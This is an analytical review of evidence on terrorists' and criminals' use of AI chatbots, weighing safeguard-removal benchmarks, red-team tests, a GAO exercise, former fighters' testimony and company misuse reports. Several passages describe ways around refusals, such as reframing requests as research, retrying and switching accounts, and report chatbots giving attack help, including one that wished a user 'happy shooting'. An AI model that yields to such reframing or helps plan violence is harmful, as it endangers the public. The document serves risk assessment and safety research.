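In Tech Against Terrorism's test, the two models stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests. People can make such models with free tools, and the original developer can't recall them once they are online.

When a model refuses almost nothing, the main limit on its help is how much it knows. Removing refusals can also make a model worse at other things. Suppose a model with its refusals removed answers all 100 requests but gets only 20 right, while a better model with safeguards refuses 80 and gets 18 of the other 20 right. An attacker would get about the same number of correct answers from each, despite the difference in refusal rates. The attacker would also have to weed out 80 wrong answers from the first model, but only two from the second.

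This protection weakens as open-weight models improve. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write code to exploit vulnerabilities. Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights. Kimi K3 is too big for a home computer, but a criminal group with money could rent enough computing power to run it and sell access to others.

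Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test open-weight models for terrorist misuse before release, and governments to track the spread of versions with their safeguards removed. It does not want to ban open-weight models, which have many legitimate uses. An obvious test would be for a developer to try to remove its own model's safeguards and measure how much of the model's ability remains. If most of it remains, results for the version with safeguards are a poor guide to what a determined group could get.

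### Requests based on court judgments

Testers usually make up their requests, so they may overlook the crimes that people most often commit. In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead based their requests on Chinese and American court judgments. They had an AI model rewrite the facts of each case as an informal first-person account, then paired the accounts with intentions that legal experts had drawn up, ranging from preparing tools to inventing an excuse afterwards. This produced 5,747 requests covering 269 types of offence.

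They gave the requests to ten models and had another model grade the replies against a set of rules, with people checking its reliability. GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models, avoided giving help in about 57% of cases under both legal systems. Most of the ten models avoided it in less than 75% of the Chinese cases and less than 70% of the American ones.

Earlier tests had made models look much safer. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 had scored over 90% on illegal activity in the SafetyBench benchmark. Tests of that kind measure whether a model can recognize an illegal act, but a model that recognizes one may still help someone commit it.

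The models were more careful about violent crimes than non-violent ones. In the Chinese cases, where Wang and colleagues could compare sentence lengths, the models were also safer for crimes with long sentences than for those with short ones. Most real cases had short sentences, so the models were weakest on the crimes courts see most. Refusals were also uneven in the terrorism benchmark, where models refused requests about bombs most often. Companies may have good reason to put the worst crimes first, but a single safety score then depends on how many ordinary crimes the test includes.

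Many of the requests that Wang and colleagues tested came from an imaginary offender who had already committed a crime and wanted a deceptive justification. Models were more likely to assist with these requests. Such help could still do harm by letting a guilty person escape punishment, but it could not have contributed to the crime itself. So "nearly half" does not mean GPT-4o would have helped commit nearly half of the crimes.

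The test is closer to field evidence than a list of invented scenarios is, because it draws on real crimes, such as rice smuggling and running an illegal casino. However, the court judgments record only what the offenders did, and a model wrote the questions they might have asked. The test also inherits the selection bias of court records. All ten models are now old, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones.

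### Ten chatbots and a 13-year-old

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested whether chatbots detect warning signs. In late 2025, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and talked with ten popular chatbots about school shootings, assassinations and attacks on places of worship. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that they ran 18 scenarios and collected 720 replies, 72 from each chatbot.

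The chatbots helped about three quarters of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases, Meta AI in 97% and Perplexity in all of them. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. The article's title quotes DeepSeek's parting words to a user who had asked about hunting rifles after expressing anger at a politician.

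CCDH's figure of three quarters is far higher than the third of replies that gave usable uplift in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, but the two tests counted different things. In one of CCDH's scenarios, the last question was where to buy knives in Dublin. Gizmodo reports that Claude refused because the user had earlier asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and a map of a particular school. A chatbot that named some shops would have given almost no uplift, since any search engine can do that, but it would have missed the warning signs in the four questions taken together.

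That failure matters even when the information is worthless, because a chatbot that notices the pattern may persuade a troubled boy to get help, or alert the company, and either could stop an attack. A chatbot's words may have helped stop one at Windsor Castle. IBTimes UK reports that Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its replies, or about 55 of 72. It refused to give usable help in 49, so in at least a few cases it discouraged violence without refusing the request.

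OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading", and Google said that the researchers had tested an older model that no longer powers Gemini. That limits what the test shows about Gemini now, but teenagers were using the older model at the time. The results are also less precise than the total of 720 replies suggests, because each chatbot gave four replies per scenario and these probably resembled each other. If all 72 of ChatGPT's replies were independent, its 61% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If the four replies in a scenario always came out the same way, the margin would be about 23 points, which is still too small to explain the gap between ChatGPT and Perplexity.

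Some models ranked similarly across tests. Claude was among the safest in both CCDH's test and Tech Against Terrorism's. Models from the French company Mistral were near the bottom of the terrorism benchmark and also did worst on the Chinese cases in Wang and colleagues' test. Because the testers used different questions, this agreement is better evidence of which safeguards are stronger than any single percentage is of how often real users get help.

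### A government test in 2026

*Artificial Intelligence*, which the US Government Accountability Office made public in November 2026, describes a test in which investigators kept trying after a refusal. In spring 2026 they covertly used the four most popular AI platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to plan attacks. Two platforms provided information for a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two provided information for attacks on the electrical grid.

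Every platform refused, removed information or suspended accounts at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards with methods that GAO describes as common. Each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. A benchmark that stopped at the first refusal could have counted some of these exchanges as successes for the safeguards.

GAO also went further than most testers in checking the answers. Its staff did their own research, watched locations and interviewed experts before they judged the plans feasible. These checks could show, for example, whether a place matched the chatbot's description, but not whether an attacker would have managed to build the bomb, which nobody tried to do.

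Four successes in four attempts are striking but don't give a precise rate. Investigators this skilled would still succeed all four times in about 6% of such tests if their true success rate were only 50%. Ordinary users may do much worse, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Each platform was tested on only one of the two kinds of attack, so the results can't show which platform was safest. GAO does not say which platform produced which plan. Newer models have come out since the spring, and the companies told GAO that they would continue to improve safety.

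GAO concluded that the information was not new, but that the platforms had combined it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The weeks or months are an estimate, because no second team planned the same attacks using only a search engine. If the estimate is right, the time saved may matter most for impulsive attackers, some of whom would otherwise lose interest before they had a plan.

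## Where do the methods disagree, and which disagreements are real?

Two findings contradict each other only if they cannot both be true. Interviewers, forum researchers, company investigators and experimenters have mostly studied different people, tasks, models, dates and outcomes, so many of the apparent contradictions between their findings are not real. But these differences also make it easy to explain away a real conflict, because any two studies differ in some way. A difference between studies explains a conflict only if it would shift the results in the direction observed.

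### Bomb-makers, beginners and repeated tries

Former Boko Haram members described practical gains from chatbots, but in Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with AI did not finish the core tasks more often than novices without it. Differences in models and dates can't explain this disagreement. The fighters mostly used chatbots from 2024 that could refuse their requests, while the novices had newer models without safety classifiers, so the novices should have gained more if the model were all that mattered.

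Differences in the people and the tasks are better explanations. Both factions chose bomb-makers and gun specialists to question the chatbots. A specialist who asks why a weapon keeps jamming already knows how it should work, needs one correction and can quickly see whether the answer helped. A novice in the trial had to carry out a long series of unfamiliar procedures and might not know which one had gone wrong. The contrast isn't complete, though, since a former member quoted by ADF Magazine gave "How can I build a bomb?" as an example question, which a bomb-maker probably wouldn't need to ask.

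The methods also measure different outcomes. In an interview, a bigger explosion counts as a gain whether or not it changed the result of an attack. Hong and colleagues' main result counted only people who completed three whole tasks, so someone who got much further with AI but did not finish counted as a failure.

The trial doesn't rule out a modest gain either. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, which would raise a 5% chance of success to 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group, nearly 30 times as many as this trial had.

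An armed group can try again after it fails, so a difference of two percentage points per try can grow over many tries. If each try has the same chance of success, p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If AI raises p from 5% to 7%, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries rises from about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) to about 77% (1 − 0.93²⁰).

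| Number of tries | At least one success at 5% per try | At least one success at 7% per try | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 7.0% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 30.4% | 7.8 |
| 20 | 64.2% | 76.6% | 12.4 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 97.3% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.5 |

The difference is largest at about 16 tries and then shrinks, because a group that can keep trying long enough will almost certainly succeed without AI. AI would still help such a group succeed sooner, reducing the average number of tries needed for a first success from 20 to about 14. After that, the group will have about 40% more successes than it would without AI for the same number of tries, however long it continues.

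The same small uplift therefore helps an organization that can survive its failures more than it helps most lone attackers. Someone who dies or goes to prison after one attempt never gets beyond the first row of the table. Repeated attempts can also do a group serious harm. Eighteen fighters died practising the motorcycle jump, and few groups could withstand 20 rounds of such losses.

Real tries aren't independent, either. Suppose half of all groups lack some essential skill and never succeed, while the others succeed 10% of the time without AI and 14% with it. The average success rates on the first try are still 5% and 7%. But after 20 tries, 44% of the groups have succeeded without AI and 48% with it, a difference of under four points instead of the twelve that independent tries would produce. Groups that can learn from failure would become more likely to succeed on later tries, and a chatbot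 that explains what went wrong might speed that up.

Repetition also magnifies the uncertainty about the size of the effect. Hong and colleagues estimated an effect of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. From a baseline of 5% per try, those limits give a 53% to 94% chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries. The fighters' claims and the trial's results can both be right, but nobody has measured an armed group's chance of success per try, with or without AI.

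### Quiet forums and serious operations

Hughes and colleagues found no widespread disruption of cybercrime in forum posts up to December 2025. Yet Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude against at least 17 organizations, and Chinese spies who used it against about 30. Both campaigns took place in 2025, while the forum study was still collecting posts, so timing doesn't explain the disagreement. Later dates and newer models may explain why the 2026 cases look even more serious.

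The findings may be compatible if a few capable users account for most of the harm that AI adds. For example, 1,000 criminals might each hit two victims a year before they all take up AI. If AI makes no difference to 990 of them but the other ten go from two victims to 17 each, the total rises from 2,000 victims to 2,150. Someone who reads the forums would correctly find that hardly anything has changed, and a company that catches the ten would correctly describe serious operations.

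In this example, the ten are responsible for the entire increase, but for only 170 of the 2,150 victims, or 8%. A small group can therefore cause most of the added harm without causing most of the total harm. The company cases are better evidence for the claim about added harm, because they show that one person with AI can reach many victims. Showing that such people cause most cybercrime would require counting everyone else's victims too.

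Rarity alone would not have hidden the ten users from the forum researchers. If the ten had written one in every 1,000 threads, a random sample of 300 threads would contain none of theirs about 74% of the time. But one of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions, and at that rate about 20 of those would be theirs. To go unnoticed, they must also have kept quiet about their methods or never used the forums. That is easy to believe of spies, because they can ask colleagues for help. It is less obvious for a criminal working alone, although he might not need a forum if an ordinary subscription gave him everything he wanted.

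Selection bias also makes the harm look more concentrated than it is. Anthropic publishes its most notable cases, so its publications would be full of exceptional users even if thousands of mediocre ones did more damage in total. Fraud could easily follow this pattern. If AI helped many fraudsters a little, no single case would be notable enough to publish, and few forum members would start a thread about such a small improvement.

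It is also doubtful that these users were all "capable" to begin with. The hackers who stole the Mexican government records were apparently rather unskilled, and Anthropic did not establish how skilled the French-speaking activist was before using AI. Persistence or a willingness to take risks may have set these people apart as much as technical ability did. The cases are better evidence that a few users were unusually effective than that they were already experts.

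The sources hardly conflict on technique, because neither the forum posts nor Anthropic's cases showed attackers using AI for entirely new methods. Anthropic saw attackers apply ordinary methods to more victims with less labour. Forum posts are a poor source of evidence for this, because a criminal who works faster has no new product to advertise.

### An 80% refusal rate

In the benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but according to HSToday, the former fighters described refusals as manageable. Most of the 27 models in the benchmark were open-weight and the results came out in July 2026, whereas the fighters mostly recalled using popular commercial chatbots in 2024. The more important difference is that the testers counted single replies, while the fighters remembered whether they had eventually got what they wanted.

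Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each request, independently of the others. Someone who asks five times then has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of getting at least one answer.

The weak point is the assumption that attempts are independent. A model with an 80% refusal rate might refuse any given question 80% of the time, more or less at random, in which case the figure of 67% is right. Or it might always refuse four questions out of five and always answer the fifth, in which case the chance of an answer would stay at 20% no matter how many times the question was repeated. A benchmark that asks each question once would give the same result in both cases. Real models are probably somewhere in between.

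Users can also reword a request. When the testers changed the stated purpose from openly harmful to research, compliance rose from 17% to 42% across all subjects. Someone who tried both versions would get an answer about 52% of the time if the two results were independent, or 42% of the time if the model accepted the research version of every request it accepted in the openly harmful version. In both cases, following the harmful version with the research version would work more often than repeating the harmful version.

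A trained group can improve its chances from one attempt to the next, because users learn from refusals and members can share methods that work. Five such attempts could produce an answer more often than the 67% expected if the attempts were independent. A former commander told Juelich, "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions," which suggests that refusals were a bigger obstacle for people without that training.

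Companies can close accounts, so a user whose request is refused may lose the chance to try again. If every refusal carried a 10% risk of losing the account for good, the chance of an answer within five independent tries would fall from 67% to 58%. Even that overstates the effect on Boko Haram, because its AI units kept accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from contacts outside Nigeria. When a company blocked one account, they moved to another.

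The benchmark and the testimony are therefore quite consistent. GAO's investigators also met refusals in spring 2026 but still got a plan from each of four platforms, so the companies' improvements since 2024 had not solved the problem by then.

### Persuasive conversations and unread posts

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models could out-persuade elite debaters, whereas the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi produced videos with at most four views each. The experimenters tested conversations in which a model answered each participant's objections, but the campaign's operators published posts and videos. The participants were also paid for their attention, unlike the campaign's audience.

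An influence operation's effect on average opinion is roughly the share of people it reaches multiplied by how far it moves each of them. Experiments measure how far people move, and company investigations mostly measure reach. The most popular post in the Rybar operation had more than 150,000 views. If each view came from a different person in a country of 10 million, the post would have reached about 1.5% of the population. Even if it had moved every reader by 21 points, as a single open conversation with AI did in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the national average would have moved by about 0.3 points. A post is unlikely to be nearly that persuasive.

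AI makes text easier to produce without giving people more time to read it. CSIS similarly argues that extremists' messages compete in crowded places online and mostly fail, and that extremists lack the expertise to evade the staff and algorithms that social media companies use to find terrorist content. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026), the terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke find little evidence that AI-generated propaganda and translations have brought Islamic State a larger audience or more recruits.

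Average opinion is the wrong outcome to measure for a terrorist group, though, because an attack needs only one or two people whose views change a lot, whereas winning an election takes small changes in many people. If one viewer in 100,000 became willing to attack, 150,000 views would produce one or two attackers, too few for an opinion survey to detect. Nobody knows the real proportion, and experiments on British policies or charitable giving can't measure it. Broekaert and Clarke argue similarly that translation could matter even if it produced only a handful of newly motivated supporters.

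The experiments would be a better guide if extremists got people into long conversations with a chatbot. CSIS expects such a chatbot could be used to recruit or mentor isolated people. Islamic State already uses automated accounts on Telegram to spread material and connect supporters, but many of these follow fixed rules and don't use AI. If somebody replaces them with models that can generate arguments, low view counts for posts and videos will no longer be reassuring.

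### Efficiency or transformation?

Specialists also disagree about what these findings mean. Some think AI will transform terrorism, while others expect it to help terrorists do much the same things more efficiently. The sceptics draw on the idea of an affordance, which is something a tool allows a particular user to do, whether or not its maker intended it. For example, a small drone lets a wedding photographer take aerial pictures and lets a militia drop grenades.

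In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), Adam Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, summarizes and answers a May 2026 article that applied this idea to generative AI. The article argued that AI offers terrorists efficiency, that many predicted threats are based on worst-case reasoning instead of demonstrated use, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt.

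Broekaert and Clarke review several theories of why terrorists take up a technology. In Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory of "lethal empowerment", violent groups tend to adopt tools that are cheap, simple, easy to conceal and sold to the general public. A chatbot on a phone meets most of these conditions. Michael Horowitz focuses instead on the group, particularly its capacity to change and its links with other groups that are innovating. His explanation fits Boko Haram, which learned from foreign trainers and set up special units.

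Other theories give reasons to expect less help from a chatbot. Brian Jackson argues that a group needs practical skill as well as written instructions, and Michael Kenney thinks practical skill matters far more. A chatbot mainly supplies instructions, though it can also comment on what went wrong. Jacob Shapiro describes a trade-off between security and efficiency, in which members who communicate more can plan better but are easier to catch. A chatbot could ease the trade-off by replacing some messages between members, or make it worse if the company running it reads the conversation and calls the police.

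CSIS mostly supports the efficiency view. It describes terrorist groups as conservative, because a failed experiment can expose the network and waste scarce money, while guns and familiar bombs usually work. It expects AI to make lower-level actors modestly more competent. Many attacks fail through stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and AI can't remove those problems. The brief also cites an Indian case over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi. According to the charge sheet, the main accused used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive device. Participants in Active Site's trial also named YouTube as their most useful resource, so we can't assume that ChatGPT alone helped the accused in Delhi.

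Efficiency gains can compound across the steps of one attack as well as across repeated tries. If an attack has five steps that each succeed 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. If AI raises every step to 70%, the attack's success rate more than doubles, to 17%. But if two of the steps depend on nerve and logistics, and AI improves only the other three, the rate is 12%. Hadley is right that small gains compound, and CSIS is right that some steps don't get easier. They disagree mainly about how many steps AI makes easier.

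Broekaert and Clarke also expect small efficiencies to compound. They think AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but raises the severity of the more likely ones only moderately. They describe four phases of adoption: flawed early experiments, refinement, a sharp rise in effective use, and finally a contest with the authorities. On this view, the clumsy uses of 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence about the later phases. But at the start, a technology that will eventually break through looks like one that will never be of much use. Broekaert and Clarke note that earlier forecasts about terrorists' use of virtual reality did not fit how Islamic State adopts technology.

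They also found that Islamic State's online supporters usually try a tool before the group's propagandists endorse it. ISKP's June 2025 bulletin called learning about AI a personal religious duty, but the media group behind it soon retracted that claim as a mistake, while leaving the rest of the article in circulation. AI-detection software rated one passage urging readers to adopt AI as entirely AI-generated.

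In Boko Haram, trainers taught commanders, who then restricted access for everyone below them. This doesn't contradict the different pattern among online supporters, who live under very different rules from fighters in a camp. Broekaert and Clarke searched Islamic State's main chat server, excluding private conversations, and found more ideas for operations than signs of anyone carrying them out. A unit like Boko Haram's would have had no reason to post there, so judging the whole movement by its supporters' chats can be misleading.

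Juelich disagrees with the sceptics. She told AFP, in an interview published by eNCA, that terrorist groups have adopted AI faster, more extensively and more systematically than researchers thought. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, had been unsure, for example, how far terrorists would take up generative AI, and expected its main effect to be general "social degradation" through disinformation, according to Computer Weekly. The article that Hadley answers came out two months before Juelich's study, so its point about the lack of demonstrated use needs updating.

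But Juelich's finding is compatible with the sceptics' main claim, which is that *d*, the change in the chance of success, is small. In the chain from attempts to harm, she has shown that *a*, the share of attempts that involve AI, may be high for at least one movement. Some accounts of her study do not clearly separate AI's adoption from its effect. Small Wars Journal concludes that terrorist groups are automating their planning and decision-making, but the former members described people who asked questions, passed on advice and left the decisions to commanders.

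Hadley's reply to the sceptics is clever because it accepts nearly all of their affordance argument and draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, then an open-weight model without safeguards, running on private hardware, is close to ideal for them.

Hadley's argument combines the advantages of small and large models. A small model is cheap and private but less capable, while the most capable models are too big for an individual's hardware. Hadley points out that somebody could run a large model as a hosted service, but then the users would have to trust the host, who could read their questions. What groups have chosen so far also suggests the argument is weak, since Boko Haram's units paid for commercial chatbots and forum members complained about the models they ran themselves. The argument will get stronger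 as small models improve.

Brian Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorists and other dangerous organizations, thinks AI will revolutionize terrorism even without any spectacular new weapon. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026), he argues that AI turns mediocre engineers into good ones and people who can't program into builders, and that raising the minimum level of ability matters as much as raising the maximum. He adds that terrorists can manage with less precise models than armies need, because they are more willing to hit the wrong people. Fishman now sells safety services to AI companies and acknowledges this commercial interest.

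He also recalls wondering in 2007 why al-Qaeda's supporters were not using social media, which they took up in earnest about three years later. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that a technology doesn't suit terrorists. Broekaert and Clarke quote the analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits that he dismissed early warnings about drones because he imagined terrorists copying large American models. They adapted small ones instead. Someone who looks only for AI-designed plagues could likewise overlook simpler misuse.

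The terms "efficiency" and "transformation" would be more useful if each were tied to different predictions. If AI only adds efficiency, the same kinds of groups should carry out familiar attacks somewhat faster or more often. If it transforms terrorism, people who used to fail should start to succeed, and groups should keep their abilities after losing their experts. Islamic State's car bombs provide a baseline for groups that lose experts. The bombs got more lethal over years of trial and error, but their quality fell towards the end of the Battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's engineers had died. If a group in that position could now maintain the quality of its bombs with a chatbot and new recruits, that would be strong evidence of transformation.

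HSToday says that the AI units made Boko Haram's capability more durable than any one member's knowledge, which suggests that AI transformed what the group could do rather than only making it more efficient. But the units depended on bomb-makers and other specialists, and the interviewees did not describe a unit that had lost them and carried on as before. The evidence up to late 2026 better supports the view that AI has made terrorists more efficient. The case for transformation is stronger in hacking, where one person has used AI agents to attack dozens of organizations.

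### What remains contradictory

Google and the former fighters disagree about whether the chatbots' answers were detailed enough to use. Differences in people or dates don't explain this disagreement, because both sides are describing the same events. The logs could settle the question for Gemini, if they still exist.

ISWAP's armed drones challenge the sceptics' claim that AI has only made it easier for terrorists to do what they could already do. Interviewees say AI let the group master the technique after other sources had not been enough. If they are right, the case is very close to a counterexample, but their testimony is the only evidence for it. Sceptics can't dismiss the case by saying Boko Haram is unusual, because their claim covers terrorism in general.

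The evidence conflicts most seriously on whether AI helps experts or beginners more. Most of the forum members who found AI useful for programming could already program, and in Hack The Box's competition, AI use was associated with better results for experienced teams and worse results for weak ones. But novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues were more than three times as accurate at computer-based biology tasks with AI as without it, and Sperisen and colleagues concluded that the AI agents of April 2026 had made hacking feasible for people without expertise.

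Part of the disagreement over whether AI helps beginners or experts more comes from how the gain is measured. A beginner whose chance of success rises from 5% to 17% has more than tripled it, while an expert who goes from 50% to 65% has gained more percentage points. For hacking, part of the conflict may come from when the studies were done, because newer agents do work that a beginner once had to understand. Neither explanation helps much with physical weapons, for which nobody has published a trial that gives the same task to experts and beginners. Whether beginners or experts gain more affects how many people one should worry about. Righetti estimates that people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering outnumber biology doctorates with the means to attempt bioterrorism by more than 100 to one.

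## How can field evidence and controlled tests be combined?

*Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024) divided research on terrorist use of AI into theories of how it might happen and tests in which experts tried to get harmful content from models. Both kinds of research tried to anticipate misuse, and neither started from people who had already used AI to cause harm. Researchers now have testimony from such people, along with court files and company records. They can test claims from these sources in experiments, and look for signs of experimental results among real users.

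### Turning the interviews into an experiment

Juelich, quoted in HSToday, wants governments, companies and researchers to test AI against "trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". A benchmark of single messages can't test for this. GAO's investigators came closer, but they needed less than 12 hours for each plan and had no comparison group. A study of organised users would have to follow teams for weeks, with some working without AI for comparison.

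The task also has to be harmless. For example, teams could repair an unfamiliar water pump in which engineers have hidden 20 faults. An AI company would provide a version of its model whose safeguards treat questions about this pump like questions about explosives. The teams would face real refusals and account closures, but anyone who got past them would learn only how to repair a pump.

The participants would be working mechanics in teams of four, since both Boko Haram factions put specialists in charge of their chatbots. For six weeks, each team would work under one of three conditions, which the researchers would assign at random:

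- Search-only teams have a search engine and a coach who teaches them to research technical problems.
- Uncoached AI teams have a search engine and one account with the model.
- Coached AI teams have a search engine, the model, a coach who teaches them to use it and deal with refusals, and a new account whenever they lose one.

The search-only teams need an expert coach too. Otherwise, researchers could credit AI with gains that came from the coaching.

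The main outcome would be the number of faults each team repairs, counted by examiners who do not know which tools the team had. The researchers would also record how many forbidden questions the model answered. Because the four people on a team influence each other's results, the sample size is the number of teams, not people. With 44 teams in each group, or 528 people in total, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between two groups. (A standard deviation measures how widely the teams' scores spread around their average.) The study could easily cost more than Active Site's trial, which cost $1.9 million and had 153 participants.

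Before starting, the researchers should state what result would count against the claim that AI helps organised users substantially. Suppose they define a substantial gain as 0.6 standard deviations. If the coached AI teams beat the search-only teams by less than about 0.18 standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval would exclude a gain that large.

The number of answers the teams obtained would help explain such a result. If the coached AI teams got many answers but repaired no more faults, that would be evidence against the claim that the answers are useful. If they got hardly any, the current safeguards may have worked, and the fighters could still be right about the chatbots of 2024. If the coached teams got no more answers than the uncoached AI teams, training would seem to matter less than the former commanders thought.

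A positive result would need careful interpretation too, because mechanics can test a pump as often as they like, while a bomb-maker may not survive a mistake. Safeguards may also be weaker for an invented subject than for a real one. The company could check this before the study by comparing how often the model refuses single questions about the pump and about explosives.

### Looking for a trial's result in the field

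Zhang and colleagues found that AI helped novices with most computer-based biology problems, but not with a set for which everyone already had the key scientific paper. If the same is true of armed groups, they should gain most from AI on equipment for which they have neither a manual nor a trainer. The stories about captured weapons fit this prediction, but Juelich published them before it was made, so they can't be used to test it.

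Researchers could use dated chat logs to check whether a trial's result holds for real malicious groups. If a trial finds that chatbots add little for people who already have a manual or a trainer, a group's questions about a weapon should become less frequent after it obtains a manual for that weapon or a trainer visits. If they don't, the trial's result may not apply to such groups, or the group may use chatbots because they are quicker than a manual.

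New interviews could also test the prediction. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports interviews from summer 2025 and early 2026, so people who have left the group since then would be new witnesses. An interviewer could ask each of them to describe the last five technical problems their unit faced and how it solved them, and mention AI only afterwards. Witnesses would then find it harder to guess which answers the interviewer hoped for. Their lists would also include problems the unit solved without AI, which are missing when an interviewer asks only about AI.

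### Past plots as a yardstick

In their trial for Amazon, Gupta and colleagues compared experts' estimates of how likely the model-assisted plans were to succeed with how often real plots had succeeded. In a database of 387 chemical plots, 214 (55%) led to the use of a chemical agent and 11 (3%) caused at least 100 casualties. The experts gave the model-assisted chemical plans an 11% chance of delivering the agent and the same chance of causing mass casualties. Their estimates were therefore below the historical rate for delivery but above the rate for mass casualties.

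The historical record is also a reason to doubt the experts' estimates. Only 11 of the 214 real uses, about 5%, caused 100 or more casualties, but by the experts' figures nearly every successful delivery would. Part of the gap may be because the imaginary attacks were aimed at large public events, but the experts may also have overestimated what an amateur's weapon would do. Gupta and colleagues also applied this check only to plans made with the model. Plans made with a search engine might have exceeded the same threshold, so exceeding it is not evidence of uplift.

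Selection bias affects the historical rates too. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of high-threat nuclear material, which suggests that the thieves succeeded about 17% of the time. But this count omits thefts that nobody noticed, which would also be successes. If there were five of those, the thieves succeeded in nine of 28 cases, or 32%.

Gupta and colleagues left skilled people out of their trial, reasoning that such people can already plan an attack without AI and that companies' safety frameworks are meant to assess whether a model enables new attackers. The interviews suggest that the same exclusion in a trial on conventional weapons would miss some of the most important users, because Boko Haram's AI units included experienced bomb-makers. A trial of AI help with conventional weapons should therefore have both a skilled group and a beginner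 group.

### How far should a witness move a belief?

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot's advice made a group's bombs more powerful. A former member then says that it did. If the claim is true, 80% of such witnesses would say so. If it is false, 40% would still say so, because they exaggerate or give the chatbot credit for a trainer's work. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two figures:

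(0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.8 ÷ 0.4) = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5

Odds of 0.5, or one to two, correspond to a probability of 33%. If witnesses were just as likely to make the claim when it was false as when it was true, the ratio would be 1 and the report should not change the researcher's mind.

A second, equally reliable witness who learned of the matter separately would double the odds again, raising the probability to 50%. But Boko Haram's trainers sometimes taught dozens of men at once. Suppose both witnesses attended the same session, and there is a 50% chance that the second merely repeats what they heard there. If he does, he agrees with the first whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise, he is as reliable as an independent witness. The chance that he agrees is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if it is false. His report multiplies the odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.7,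 or about 1.29, and the probability rises from 33% to 39%.

An experiment can be added in the same way. Suppose the pump study would show a clear benefit 70% of the time if AI helps such groups, and 10% of the time if it doesn't.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 20% |
| One witness | 2 | 33% |
| One witness, then an independent one | 2 | 50% |
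| One witness, then another from the same room | 1.29 | 39% |
| Two witnesses from the same room, then a clear benefit in the study | 7 | 82% |
| Two witnesses from the same room, then no clear benefit | 0.33 | 18% |

The study shifts the belief much further than another witness from the same room would, but only because these numbers assume that pumps are a good stand-in for bombs. Someone who doubts this might put the chance of seeing a clear benefit at 50% if the belief is true and 30% if it is false. A clear benefit would then raise the probability from 39% to only 52%.

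### What companies and governments test for

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for specific risks and tie release decisions to them. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) finds that these frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks do not treat terrorism as a separate risk, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of the most destructive weapons. All three companies ban terrorist use of their products, and some test for extremism. But without a threshold for terrorism, a company has not said how bad a test result must be to delay a release.

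Official frameworks have similar gaps. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but does not list terrorism separately. Britain's AISI tests for criminal misuse without naming terrorism, and the main US risk framework doesn't mention it. The United Nations has published a voluntary guide to AI and violent extremism, but it places no duties on developers.

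*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The review is voluntary, is meant for the models most capable of cyberattacks, and gives the government no authority to block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026). The order also makes cybercrime enforcement a priority, as *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) notes. A model poor at hacking but very good at planning a bombing could therefore fall outside the review. The government has other powers, and in June it temporarily placed export controls on two Anthropic models. But Heath knows of no public case in which a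 government has restricted an AI model's export because of terrorism.

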